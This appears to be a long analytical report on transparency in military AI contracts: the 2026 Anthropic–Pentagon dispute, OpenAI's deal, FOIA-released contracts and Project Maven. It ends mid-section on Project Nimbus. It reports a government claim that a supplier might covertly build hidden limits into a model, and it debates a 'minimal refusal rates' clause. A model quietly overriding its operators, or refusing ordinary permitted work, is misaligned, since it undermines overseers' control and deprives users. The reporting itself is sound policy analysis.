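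Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to allow all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either label it a "supply chain risk", a designation meant for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage military systems, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. One official told Axios that the Pentagon was still talking to Anthropic only because "we need them and we need them now".

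Axios reported both threats after the meeting, and Amodei publicly confirmed them on February 26 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. He pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential, and wrote that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. O'Brien (2026) reports in *Former General sees Pentagon painting 'bullseye' on Anthropic* that the company also complained that a compromise the Pentagon offered came with "legalese". This may well have been a fair description, but Amodei's statement did not quote the draft, so readers had to rely on the company's description.

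At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company. The same day, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI had a deal.

### What OpenAI published on February 28

OpenAI posted two paragraphs of excerpts the next day. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI claimed that the contract protected the two limits Anthropic had fought for and a third, on high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores.

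The first published clause let the Pentagon use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes", essentially the wording Anthropic had refused. It then barred the system from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This ban only repeats other rules, so if none of them requires a human to control a particular weapon, the clause does not require it either.

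The second paragraph dealt with intelligence work. The Pentagon would handle private information in line with the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches, and several other authorities, including Executive Order 12333, a presidential order on intelligence gathering. The Pentagon would not use the system for "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities". A lawyer could read that phrase in at least two ways. It might ban all unconstrained monitoring, or only monitoring that the listed authorities already forbid.

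Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*, collected several weak points that critics found in the deal within a couple of days. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, explained that the government may lawfully buy Americans' data from brokers. Using an AI model to analyse enough of this data could amount to mass surveillance without breaking any law. Mike Masnick, who founded the technology blog Techdirt, argued that the deal "absolutely does allow for domestic surveillance" because it relied on Executive Order 12333. Under that order, agencies can collect communications outside the United States and keep any Americans' messages they pick up incidentally.

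Jain also objected that the Pentagon could change the policies the contract cited. OpenAI wrote in its post that the contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen the limits. The excerpts support this only in part. They cite the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by its date, January 25, 2023, which suggests the parties meant that version, but the phrases "applicable law" and "Department policy" are undated. OpenAI may have relied on another clause it did not publish.

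### The additions of March 2

On Monday, March 2, Altman announced new wording stating that OpenAI's system would not be "intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals" and that the Pentagon understood this to prohibit "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with personal information it had bought. Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* reported that Altman had gone to Michael to rework the contract after a widespread backlash, and that the parties had not yet formally signed the new language.

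OpenAI's revision of its Pentagon agreement is the best available evidence that publishing the text of an AI agreement can change its terms. The published clause covered only "private information". Critics pointed out that this left out purchased data, and within three days of announcing the deal OpenAI had negotiated a sentence about such data. Outsiders probably could not have identified the omission from Altman's first announcement, which said only that the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance.

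Other things may have contributed. Amodei had described the problem of purchased data in his February 26 statement, so OpenAI could have known about it without publishing anything. OpenAI also faced pressure unrelated to the wording. Altman had publicly backed Anthropic hours before taking a deal with the Pentagon, and he later admitted that the rush "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Protesters gathered outside OpenAI's offices, and the San Antonio Observer's *OpenAI Quietly Rewrites Pentagon Deal After Surveillance Concern* (2026) relayed reports that more people were uninstalling ChatGPT. The anger probably explains why OpenAI reopened the contract, and the published text explains why it changed that particular phrase.

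It is less clear how much the Pentagon gave up. An official told Axios that the addition showed the dispute "was never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". If the Pentagon never planned to do this kind of surveillance, it gave up nothing by agreeing to the sentence. But the website Circlo reported that the talks with Anthropic had broken down when officials asked the company to delete a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data", which Amodei considered his main concern. If that thinly sourced account is accurate, the Pentagon publicly gave OpenAI something close to what it had privately refused Anthropic a few days earlier.

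The new wording also had gaps. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, published on March 8, focused on the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". Agencies have long argued that collecting Americans' data while targeting foreigners is legal, because the Americans are not the target. In 2013 James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, told the Senate that the NSA did not collect data on millions of Americans, or at least "not wittingly". Documents leaked by Edward Snowden a few months later showed that it did. The clause also leaves "surveillance" undefined. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the US Army, doubted that the Pentagon would use that word for compiling a file on someone from government and commercial databases.

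### The promise on intelligence agencies

With the additions of March 2, OpenAI also wrote that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the company's services. This limit would have mattered more than any of the published clauses, because it would have kept the system away from the people most likely to do the surveillance. But OpenAI did not publish a clause containing it.

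Carson thought this was suspicious. He told NBC News that OpenAI's staff "have been happy to show contract language when it benefited them", and he had reluctantly concluded that the provision did not exist. The evidence didn't establish that, since a company can have other reasons for keeping a clause private, and the Pentagon may have asked it to. Carson also has an interest in the matter, because he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but his argument doesn't depend on his motives. A company that publishes its favourable clauses and only describes the others gives readers reason to assume the worst about the rest.

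Even OpenAI and its chief executive described the deal differently. OpenAI wrote in its post that work for the intelligence agencies would require "a new agreement", while Altman wrote on X that it would require "a follow-on modification" to the existing contract. These may mean the same thing, but modifying a contract could be quicker and attract less attention than signing a new one. The contract would show which description was right, and whether the Pentagon had made a binding promise or just given an assurance during the talks.

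Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, promised a fuller explanation of the terms but later told a user on X, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you." She had also claimed that the Pentagon had no legal authority to buy and analyse commercial data at scale. The Intercept pointed to a declassified government report from 2022 that described the practice. Her mistake is a good reason not to rely on a company's summary of its own contract, since even an honest summary may rest on a misunderstanding of the law.

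Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, told The Intercept: "There is nothing OpenAI can do to clarify this except release the contract." He suggested that OpenAI either knew the limits were weak or understood the contract differently from the Pentagon. The parties themselves would want to fix only the second problem, and outside lawyers reading the full text might find it before it causes a dispute. Brian McGrail of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called the additions "a step in the right direction" but still wanted to see the whole contract before saying anything with confidence.

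SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) explained that the February deal revised a contract OpenAI had won in 2025. The company had not published the original contract either, so readers who had only a few paragraphs could not rule out that a clause elsewhere in it defined a term or determined which document prevails if two conflict.

### OpenAI's reliance on technical safeguards

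OpenAI mainly replied that its critics were paying too much attention to the wording. The Pentagon would reach OpenAI's models only through the cloud, where the company would run its own "safety stack", including classifiers that detect forbidden uses. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances would be involved. OpenAI could therefore "independently verify" that nobody had crossed its limits, and it could end the contract if the government broke the terms.

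This argument has some merit. Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon were purely contractual, and Lin found that the company could neither see what the military asked Claude nor change or shut down a model once it was in use. A filter that blocks a request works even if the contract has a loophole. OpenAI also argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the device itself, which its contract did not allow. This argument is weaker, because a model in the cloud could presumably still choose targets for a weapon with a good data connection.

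But the safeguards depend on the contract too. OpenAI wrote that it kept "full discretion" over its safety stack, but it did not publish the clause granting that discretion. Readers could not tell whether the Pentagon could demand changes to a filter that blocked too many requests, or what would happen if an engineer objected to a use that the Pentagon considered lawful. According to CNBC, which The Intercept cited, Altman told employees that Hegseth would have the final say over how the Pentagon used the technology. Outsiders cannot inspect the filters, so relying on them means trusting the company's engineers instead of the contract.

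OpenAI also claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, "including Anthropic's", though it said elsewhere that this was based on what it knew. Readers would have needed both contracts to check the comparison, and neither was public.

### What each side gained and lost in public

More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation, and the company estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if they stood in full. The dispute also brought Anthropic support that it could not have won in private. By February 27, more than 200 employees of Google and OpenAI had signed an open letter backing its limits, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026), and the number later reached nearly 900. Some of the rival companies' employees also backed Anthropic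 in court.

The Pentagon got its preferred wording from OpenAI and showed other suppliers what might happen if they refused. But it had to reopen the OpenAI deal within days, and it ended up in two lawsuits. OpenAI got the contract but also some of the blame. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led its work on hardware and robotics, left over the controversy, according to Fortune (2026).

A legal dispute arose over how far the publicity itself had caused Anthropic's losses. In a four-page memorandum dated March 2, Michael justified the designation partly by accusing Anthropic of using the talks for its own public relations and behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin blocked the measures on March 26. She wrote that punishing the company for "bringing public scrutiny to the government's contracting position" was illegal retaliation (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Judge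 blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic*).

The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. At a July hearing in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, its lawyer argued that AI models are opaque, so the Pentagon has to trust the supplier not to build in hidden limits. But when Lin asked for the specific facts behind the loss of trust, the lawyer's answer included Anthropic's public disclosure of the nature of the negotiations, according to live notes in Parloff (2026). A customer can reasonably prefer suppliers who keep negotiations private, but that doesn't mean it can blacklist one for disclosing them.

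Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on August 27. She noted that the limits had been in place for two years while the Pentagon praised Claude, and that nobody had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute was in the news. But Hegseth had also excluded Anthropic under a second law, and challenges under that law go to a different court. On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld that exclusion by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for it, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider on October 13. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. The company warned that the ruling leaves American firms open to punishment for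 refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. For now, a developer considering whether to describe its negotiations publicly has one judge's assurance that the government may not retaliate, but Anthropic is still excluded.

These events all involved publicity during a negotiation, so they don't show that publishing a signed agreement provokes retaliation. OpenAI published parts of its Pentagon contract, evidently with the Pentagon's cooperation, and the Pentagon agreed to strengthen those parts.

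### Whether publicity hardened positions

There are good reasons to think that it did. Once Hegseth had ordered an "any lawful use" clause into every contract, making an exception for Anthropic would have looked like a retreat. Amodei had stated his limits publicly and to his own employees, and could hardly abandon them. The public language also became harsher. Michael called Amodei a "liar" with a "God complex" on social media (Nolan, 2026, *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a 'liar' with a 'God complex'*), while the emails between the two men remained polite.

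But the emails also show that the two sides disagreed from the start. Amodei stated the same two limits in private that he later stated in public, and Michael rejected them in private too. On February 15 Amodei was still trying to clear up misunderstandings, writing in an email reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026) that some of Anthropic's intent "may have gotten lost in the back and forth on legal language". On February 26, the day of his public statement, he told Michael that the Pentagon's latest draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines".

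The most surprising email is from March 4, after Hegseth had formally designated Anthropic a risk. Michael wrote that "we are very close here" and attached new contract language. So the public quarrel had not stopped the private talks, which may even have been making real progress. Lin thought officials might have quietly made a deal once they had punished the company publicly.

It is not clear what ended those talks. On the same day, The Information published an internal post in which Amodei had called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". The next day, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) apologised for the post's tone and denied that Anthropic had leaked it. The leak can't have helped, but there seems to be no evidence that it was decisive. A leaked private message is also very different from a published contract, because the parties to a contract have agreed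 on every word of it.

### Playing the companies against each other

At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from that have never raised" Anthropic's concerns. Anthropic could not check this. The Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI at the time. The employees who signed the open letter wrote that it was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the others would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand" (quoted by Nolan).

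Hegseth's remark is hard to reconcile with what OpenAI said three days later. Altman shared Anthropic's worries about surveillance and autonomous weapons, and OpenAI listed both among its own limits. Perhaps OpenAI had not raised them with Hegseth by February 24, or had raised them only as conditions it was willing to leave to existing law. Either way, Anthropic did not know what its closest competitor was asking for when it had to decide whether to refuse.

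Buyers usually behave this way. A government buying software wants suppliers to compete and has no duty to tell one what another has offered. The tactic is more troubling when companies compete over safeguards, because the public is worse off if each gives up a limit that all of them would have preferred to keep. If the terms of the existing contracts had been public, each company would at least have known which limits the Pentagon had already accepted from the others.

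OpenAI seems to have seen the advantage of common terms. It asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every developer and to settle with Anthropic, and it hoped the March additions would "create a pathway" for other companies. Michael sent his "very close" email two days after those additions were published. Their wording may have given him and Amodei a model to work from, though neither is known to have said so.

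Publication could also have helped the Pentagon. If OpenAI's acceptance of "all lawful purposes" had been published, officials could have told every later supplier that a leading developer had already agreed to it. A public contract strengthens later suppliers' bargaining position if the first company to sign got good terms, but otherwise weakens it. Anthropic would also not have learned about the offers OpenAI was still discussing on February 24, because a rule covering signed agreements would not apply to unfinished ones.

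### Terms that came out in court

Most of what is known about Anthropic's terms came out because the company sued. Lin's court made the emails public on June 30, less than four months after Anthropic filed its complaint. Many freedom of information cases take much longer.

The record confirmed one of Amodei's main claims from February, that the two forbidden uses had never been part of Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon. The government did not dispute this in court. The record also showed that the military version of Anthropic's usage policy let the Pentagon use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, to carry out offensive cyber operations and for some kinds of intelligence collection, which readers of Amodei's statement might not have guessed.

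Michael's memorandum warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it had no technical means of doing so. The government did not rebut this evidence, and argued in later filings that the company might instead secretly build its moral views into a model before delivery. The US District Court for the Northern District of California took this change of argument as a sign that the original risk assessment had little support. Without a lawsuit, the public would have had only Hegseth's announcement.

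Litigation, however, discloses only what the parties need to argue about, and only if one of them sues. OpenAI and the Pentagon had no such dispute, so no court examined the clauses of their agreement. Even in Anthropic's case, some facts stayed secret. The government relied on a question that an Anthropic executive had asked about the use of Claude in a military operation, but when Lin asked what the question was, the government's lawyer said the answer was not suitable for the public record.

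## The Pentagon contracts released through a lawsuit

Court filings revealed Anthropic's terms, but for months the public had only what The Intercept (2026) called "snippets" of OpenAI's contract. The Intercept obtained much more by suing the Pentagon under the Freedom of Information Act, though it could not establish whether OpenAI had agreed to one of the clauses it received.

### What the Pentagon announces

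The Pentagon publishes a short notice when it awards a large contract. The notice for OpenAI's contract, from June 2025, is about a hundred words long. It gives the company's name, the contract's value ($200 million), the expected completion date (July 2026) and the office in charge, and describes the work as prototypes for "critical national security challenges in both warfighting and enterprise domains". It leaves out what the armed forces may do with the models and whether the company can object.

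HigherGov, a company that compiles data on federal contracts, lists the same agreement as worth up to $1,999,999, a hundredth of the announced $200 million. The $200 million was probably a ceiling, and the database recorded only the money the Pentagon committed at the start. The entry for Anthropic's contract has the same gap. By the end of March 2026, HigherGov had noted two changes to OpenAI's entry since the award. The end date had moved from June 2026 to June 2027, and the value had risen by one dollar. In the meantime, OpenAI had agreed to put its models on classified networks and had announced new limits on surveillance, but the entry showed neither.

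These contracts are other transaction agreements, which are exempt from most procurement rules, including some reporting rules. The researcher Jack Poulson explained in *Pentagon confirms erasure of Project Maven-related contract records* that USASpending.gov, the government's main public spending website, left such agreements out. They appeared only in an older and clumsier database. Even a Microsoft deal worth up to $22 billion for augmented reality goggles was missing from the main site.

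A contract can also be classified in whole or in part. Often the main text is unclassified and the sensitive details are in an annex that only people with security clearances may read. Procurement rules let officials leave an award out of the databases if listing it would compromise national security or reveal classified information. Smaller purchases can be just as opaque. 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test Are Just Whole Pages* reported that the Air Force's research laboratory had paid a generative AI company a little over $100,000 and had answered the reporters' FOIA request with fully blacked-out pages.

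Congress can see more than the public, but no general rule requires the Pentagon to send it every contract. Agencies cannot use FOIA exemptions to withhold information from Congress, though the Justice Department reads this as covering committees and treats a request from a single member much like one from the public. The defence committees also write classified annexes to their annual bills, and members can read these annexes in secure rooms. In 2025, section 4022 of Title 10 required the Pentagon to notify those committees before signing a prototype agreement expected to cost more than $500 million. The four AI contracts could cost $800 million in total, but at $200 million each they fell well below the threshold. Committees could still ask for the contracts if they knew what to ask for. The Brennan Center argued in a study of the military AI business that the Pentagon discloses so little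 about the systems it is adopting, even their basic types, that legislators cannot oversee them properly.

### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon is not always the party that wants secrecy most. In September 2017 Google agreed to work on Project Maven, a programme that used AI to help drone operators recognise objects in their footage. Google worked through ECS Federal, a Virginia contractor, so the government's contract was with a company few people had heard of.

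The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) showed that Google's silence about the work was deliberate. Aileen Black, who led Google's sales to the US government, told colleagues that the terms prevented press releases without mutual consent, and that the Defense Department "will not say anything about Google without our approval". Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist of Google's cloud business, worried about headlines accusing the company of secretly building AI weapons. Black thought the news would come out anyway, possibly through FOIA, and asked, "Wouldn't it be best to have it released on our terms?", but Google never announced the work.

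The news broke in March 2018. About a dozen employees resigned and thousands signed a petition against the contract. Diane Greene, who ran the cloud business, told staff that it was worth "only" $9 million. In the leaked emails, Black had put Google's share at $15 million over 18 months and expected spending on the programme to grow to $250 million a year. Employees deciding whether to protest could not check either figure against the contract. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google had decided by the start of June not to renew the contract.

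People can reasonably see Maven as an argument for or against secrecy. Google might never have signed if it had expected to publish the contract, which would matter to anyone who wants the armed forces to have the best available AI. But concealment delayed the protest by only about six months, and it gave employees a second grievance besides the drone work. Some would have objected however Google had announced the work, so it is hard to say how much of the anger was about the secrecy.

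By 2026 Google had its own classified deal, which it could defend in a way that had not been possible in 2018. Fortune (2026) pointed out in May that Google could tell its critics that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted similar terms allowing "any lawful purpose". Knowing its competitors' terms probably made the clause easier for Google to defend.

The Maven records have stayed secret for much longer than the contract lasted. In March 2018 Sam Biddle, a reporter at The Intercept, asked the Pentagon for its records on Google's part in the project. The Pentagon found about 5,000 pages and withheld them all, relying mainly on a law that protects "critical infrastructure security information". The law's examples include information about explosives, hazardous chemicals and pipelines. In a memo reproduced by The Intercept (2019), a senior Pentagon official, Lisa Hershman,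 wrote that releasing information about Maven, "individually or in the aggregate", would expose weaknesses in the department's approach to AI and could endanger lives. Steven Aftergood, a secrecy expert at the Federation of American Scientists, doubted that every page had to be withheld. He called such blanket claims "the path of least resistance" because they spare an agency from reading the records closely.

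Biddle sued in 2023. In September 2024, six and a half years after the request, Judge Timothy Kelly of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in *Biddle v. Department of Defense* that the Pentagon had not justified its refusal. It had never identified the infrastructure, and Kelly remarked that "an 'approach' is not usually considered 'infrastructure.'" The department had also given only two sentences to explain why it could not release any part of any page. But Kelly did not order it to release anything. Because national security might be at stake, he let the department try again, provided that it raised all its exemptions at once. No later ruling seems to have been reported. Other requests to the Pentagon have waited longer. Lauren Harper of the Freedom of the Press Foundation found that its oldest pending FOIA request was nearly 4,400 days old, or about 12 years.

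Information the government has already published can also disappear. Poulson's *$142 million AI drone warfare contract from 'Project Maven' was silently erased* describes a Maven contract with ECS Federal that vanished from both public databases and was not on the government's separate list of deleted contracts. A related ECS contract worth about $52 million also disappeared. Ten days after Poulson asked why, a defence official cited the national security rule and another for agencies not covered by ordinary procurement rules, but would not say which applied. Poulson had kept copies, so anyone can still look the contracts up. The deletion mainly made them harder to find for people who did not already know about them.

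### What the four contracts revealed

The Intercept obtained its 400 pages of newer AI contracts by suing, with the help of a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The Intercept dates the four original agreements, with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, to July 2025, but HigherGov lists a June 16 start date for OpenAI's.

The public already knew that the companies were building prototypes, but not how much else they had agreed to do. All four contracts have a section on information sharing. In return for the companies' advice, the Pentagon may give them test data, briefings on its missions and the threats it faces, and its plans for adopting AI. The companies' engineers and policy experts also join military staff in tabletop exercises, where they talk through an imagined crisis. Google has extra duties, including seminars on the responsible use of AI and briefings on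 how America's adversaries use it.

The companies also agreed to hold "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", in which they predict dangers their own future models could create. According to the contracts, this should help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called this arrangement a conflict of interest. Khlaaf said the labs' forecasts so far had offered little evidence and tended to emphasise risks that suit the labs, such as an AI arms race.

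It is reasonable to worry about AI companies advising the Pentagon, because a company that tells it to expect an arms race is also encouraging it to buy more AI. But the labs know more than anyone else about their next models, and a military that refused to ask them would be badly informed. The Pentagon needs a second opinion, and the released pages do not show whether it gets one. None of this sounds like a military secret, yet outsiders could notice it only by reading the contracts, because none of it appears in the hundred-word notice.

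Other phrases are easier to misread. All four contracts mention refining models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems". Sophia Goodfriend, who studies AI and warfare at Cambridge, told The Intercept that the documents cast doubt on the limits that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI claim to have placed on the military. They may, but "autonomous systems" can include supply trucks and surveillance drones as well as weapons, and Anthropic's stated limit covered only weapons that attack without human control. No one could show that a company had broken its word unless the contracts defined the term.

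OpenAI's amendment of February 27, 2026 extended its work to classified networks and provided for the company to place its engineers with the military. They could go to "warfighting support settings", including the regional commands that run American operations abroad. The government blacked out the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section. The Intercept found no such section in the documents it received about Google or xAI, but it was still waiting for the documents on their classified work, where a comparable section would most likely appear.

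The documents also cannot show how the armed forces have used the models. According to The Intercept, the Wall Street Journal reported in March that US Central Command had used Anthropic's Claude in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets, despite Hegseth's ban. When Bloomberg News asked Dario Amodei whether the company's tools had played a part in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he did not know. The public could not learn this from the contract if even the supplier cannot find out.

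### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

One of the documents is an updated version of OpenAI's contract labelled P00003, which should be the third change to the contract under US agencies' normal numbering. It lists what OpenAI had to deliver, including the testing and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defines as models "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". A refusal is when a chatbot declines to help a user with something dangerous. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes what happened when its reporters tried to confirm that OpenAI had signed this version.

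The reporters had good reason to think the document was the signed contract. They had requested only final, executed contracts, expressly excluding drafts, and none of the pages they received was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document was the signed version. The Intercept then contacted OpenAI for comment. Within hours, the lawyer told the reporters to disregard the confirmation, saying the Pentagon needed more time to look into the matter.

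Trevor Tiedeman, an assistant to the under secretary for research and engineering, then got in touch and suggested there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing". He thought the document might be a draft but was not sure. He promised a full account of how FOIA officers had selected it, how the department had cleared it and how its lawyers had vouched for it, and said he would look into sharing the right version. He then stopped replying. Days later the Justice Department lawyer said the document was not the final version and the "correct document" would follow, but gave no definite date.

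No report of its release seems to have appeared by early December 2026, about three months later.

The two denials differ slightly. OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said that the company "has never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates'", and that it had rejected the wording when the Pentagon proposed it. The Pentagon's spokesperson said only that the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. That would also be true if the clause had been in force for three weeks in February and the next amendment had replaced it, though the spokesperson may not have chosen the word "active" so carefully.

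OpenAI's account is probably right, because a company would be foolish to deny a clause so flatly when the government had promised to give the real text to a news organisation that was also suing the company over copyright. But a separate document that The Intercept received complicates this account. OpenAI and the government both signed it on February 6, and it records OpenAI's agreement to an expanded version P00003. The signed page gives the version number but not the text, so if the Pentagon's draft and the final version both carried that number, the page cannot show which one OpenAI accepted.

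The February 27 amendment has a section with the same heading, "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models", and the government blacked out all the text beneath it. So OpenAI was apparently still going to deliver Mission Models, but readers cannot see how the amendment defines them.

It's also unclear how much the clause would have mattered. Khlaaf took "minimal refusal" to mean few safeguards or none. The consumer version of ChatGPT declines to rank targets for a drone strike, and a military model that did the same would be of little use for planning strikes. But a low refusal rate could also be fairly harmless, since an army medic who asks how a nerve agent works should get an answer. The clause also might not have contradicted OpenAI's later promises, because the company said that separate filters would detect forbidden uses, and a model that rarely refuses could run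 behind them. The word "minimal" is open to dispute, so a reader would want to know whether the contract set a number and who decided which refusals were excessive.

### Knowing which version the parties signed

FOIA is supposed to be a more dependable source of government documents than leaks or company summaries. Here the request was precise and the government's lawyer vouched for the document, but it may still have been wrong. If so, everyone who handled the file missed the error. A requester who had not called OpenAI would have published the clause as part of the signed contract, and nobody outside the two parties could have shown otherwise.

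The confusion hurt OpenAI too. If Evans was telling the truth, the company refused a demand many of its critics would have wanted it to refuse, but got a headline suggesting the opposite. Publishing the full contract in February would have prevented this. OpenAI could have settled the matter in September by publishing the signed page, as it had published other excerpts to defend itself. It did not give The Intercept the full contract, perhaps because the Pentagon would not allow it to.

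The dispute shows that a released document is of limited use unless readers know its date, who signed it and which earlier text it replaced. The latest OpenAI document that The Intercept described is dated February 27, so it cannot contain the surveillance wording that OpenAI announced on March 2. Someone who read all 400 pages could wrongly conclude that the company had made that wording up. A complete, dated list of amendments would prevent this mistake, even if the government withheld parts of each amendment. HigherGov's record lists changes to the contract only as dates and sums of money.

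### The security case for redaction

The government blacked out the newer items on the list of tools the Pentagon had ordered, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. Military secrecy can be a very good reason, because a list of the tools an army has ordered also shows what it cannot yet do. The names of the bases where OpenAI's engineers work would help a spy, and so might a description of exactly which requests the company's filters flag. In a memo on Maven, Hershman also argued that harmless details can become dangerous in combination. This is a serious argument, but it has no obvious limit, because an official can make it about any fact.

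In a narrower British case, someone asked the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which designs and builds Britain's nuclear warheads, for the value of its contract with the computer maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise. According to the ICO's *Atomic Weapons Establishment* (2026), the Information Commissioner decided on January 7 that AWE could withhold the figure under the national security exemption in section 24 of Britain's Freedom of Information Act. AWE had broken the rules on how to refuse a request, but the Commissioner required no further action.

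The published summary doesn't explain why the price would be sensitive. One possible reason is that it might help a rival estimate how much computing power AWE had bought. Hewlett Packard Enterprise builds supercomputers, and a country that no longer tests warheads relies on computers to simulate them. The Canary, a British news website, quoted broader reasons AWE gave for withholding details of its spending, though possibly in answer to a different request. AWE argued that disclosure could disrupt procurement for Britain's nuclear deterrent and help adversaries impersonate its staff.

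AWE publishes some prices. Find Tender's *Manufacturing* (2025), a notice on the government's procurement website, covers an AWE contract worth £58,730.81, with the supplier's name withheld. In Find Tender's *Procurement* (2026), AWE disclosed that it was spending £429,532 on "special purpose trial hardware" but withheld other details on national security grounds. So AWE hid the price when people knew the supplier, but in the 2025 notice it published the price and hid the supplier. This may be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if officials thought the danger lay in people knowing both.

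The Pentagon announced the supplier and price of its AI contracts but withheld the terms. Publishing the price was defensible, since a $200 million ceiling reveals little about military capability when anybody can buy access to a version of the same models. The AWE decision offers only limited support for withholding the terms. The Commissioner allowed one number in one contract to stay secret, in a field where that number could plausibly reveal something about nuclear weapons. Nothing in the decision suggests that an authority may black out a whole section on who supervises a system.

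Some of "System Oversight" may deserve protection. If it names the people who review flagged requests or describes how the filters work, a hacker with stolen access could use that. But a section with this title probably also covers whether OpenAI may suspend the service and whom it must tell if it finds a forbidden use. An enemy would probably gain little from knowing these terms. The section on testing may also contain terms that could be published safely. In an AI Now Institute commentary on the 2025 contracts, Khlaaf warned that proper testing usually takes far longer than their schedules seemed to allow, and noted that the Pentagon had recently halved its independent testing office. If the contract requires OpenAI to finish certain tests before soldiers use a model, publishing that clause would answer part of this criticism without revealing the results.

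The government's handling of the two versions also makes its redactions harder to trust. It released the definition of Mission Models in P00003 and then blacked out everything under the same heading in the February 27 amendment. The later text may contain more detail, or the first release may have been a mistake, as Tiedeman implied. If it was a mistake, the government has not yet explained what harm the release did.

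Outsiders can't tell whether the government was right to black out the text because they can't read it, but a judge can. In the Maven case, Kelly told the Pentagon that it could submit material for the court to read in private if it needed to, and the judge in The Intercept's newer lawsuit has the same power to inspect the "System Oversight" section.

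## Project Nimbus: Israel's cloud contract with Google and Amazon, known from leaks

Readers of the redacted Pentagon contracts could at least see that OpenAI's had a section on oversight. Google and Amazon signed a contract with Israel in 2021 that, according to leaked documents, contains a clause that works only if it stays secret.

### What the parties announced in 2021

Under the $1.2 billion contract, known as Project Nimbus, Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS) store data and run software for the Israeli state. They also supply AI tools, including software that detects objects in images and videos. Israel's Finance Ministry publicly announced that the project would serve the government, the defence system and other groups in the economy (Scheer, 2021, *Israel signs cloud services deal with Amazon, Google*).

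Google's announcement a day later did not mention defence. *Google Cloud selected to provide cloud services* (Daniels, 2021) listed healthcare, transport and education, but also referred to "all government entities". The contract would run for seven years, and Israel could extend it to 23 years. Google expected the Ministry of Defense to be its biggest customer under the contract, bringing in about $525 million by 2028, compared with $208 million from the rest of the central government, according to internal files described in The New York Times' *Google worried Israeli contract could enable human rights violations*.

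Israel also disclosed one of the contract's more unusual terms. When reporters asked whether the companies could shut down their services, Zviel Ganz, a Finance Ministry lawyer, replied, "According to the tender requirements, the answer is no." Ganz added that they could not refuse to serve particular agencies, Data Center Dynamics reported. That July, Boaz Maoz, who ran Google Cloud in Israel, said that the company would "honor every word in the contract" whatever its employees thought. Maoz also saw no contradiction between the contract and Google's terms of service, according to *Only the State of Israel will decide what is done* (Orbach, 2021).

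### Whose terms of service applied

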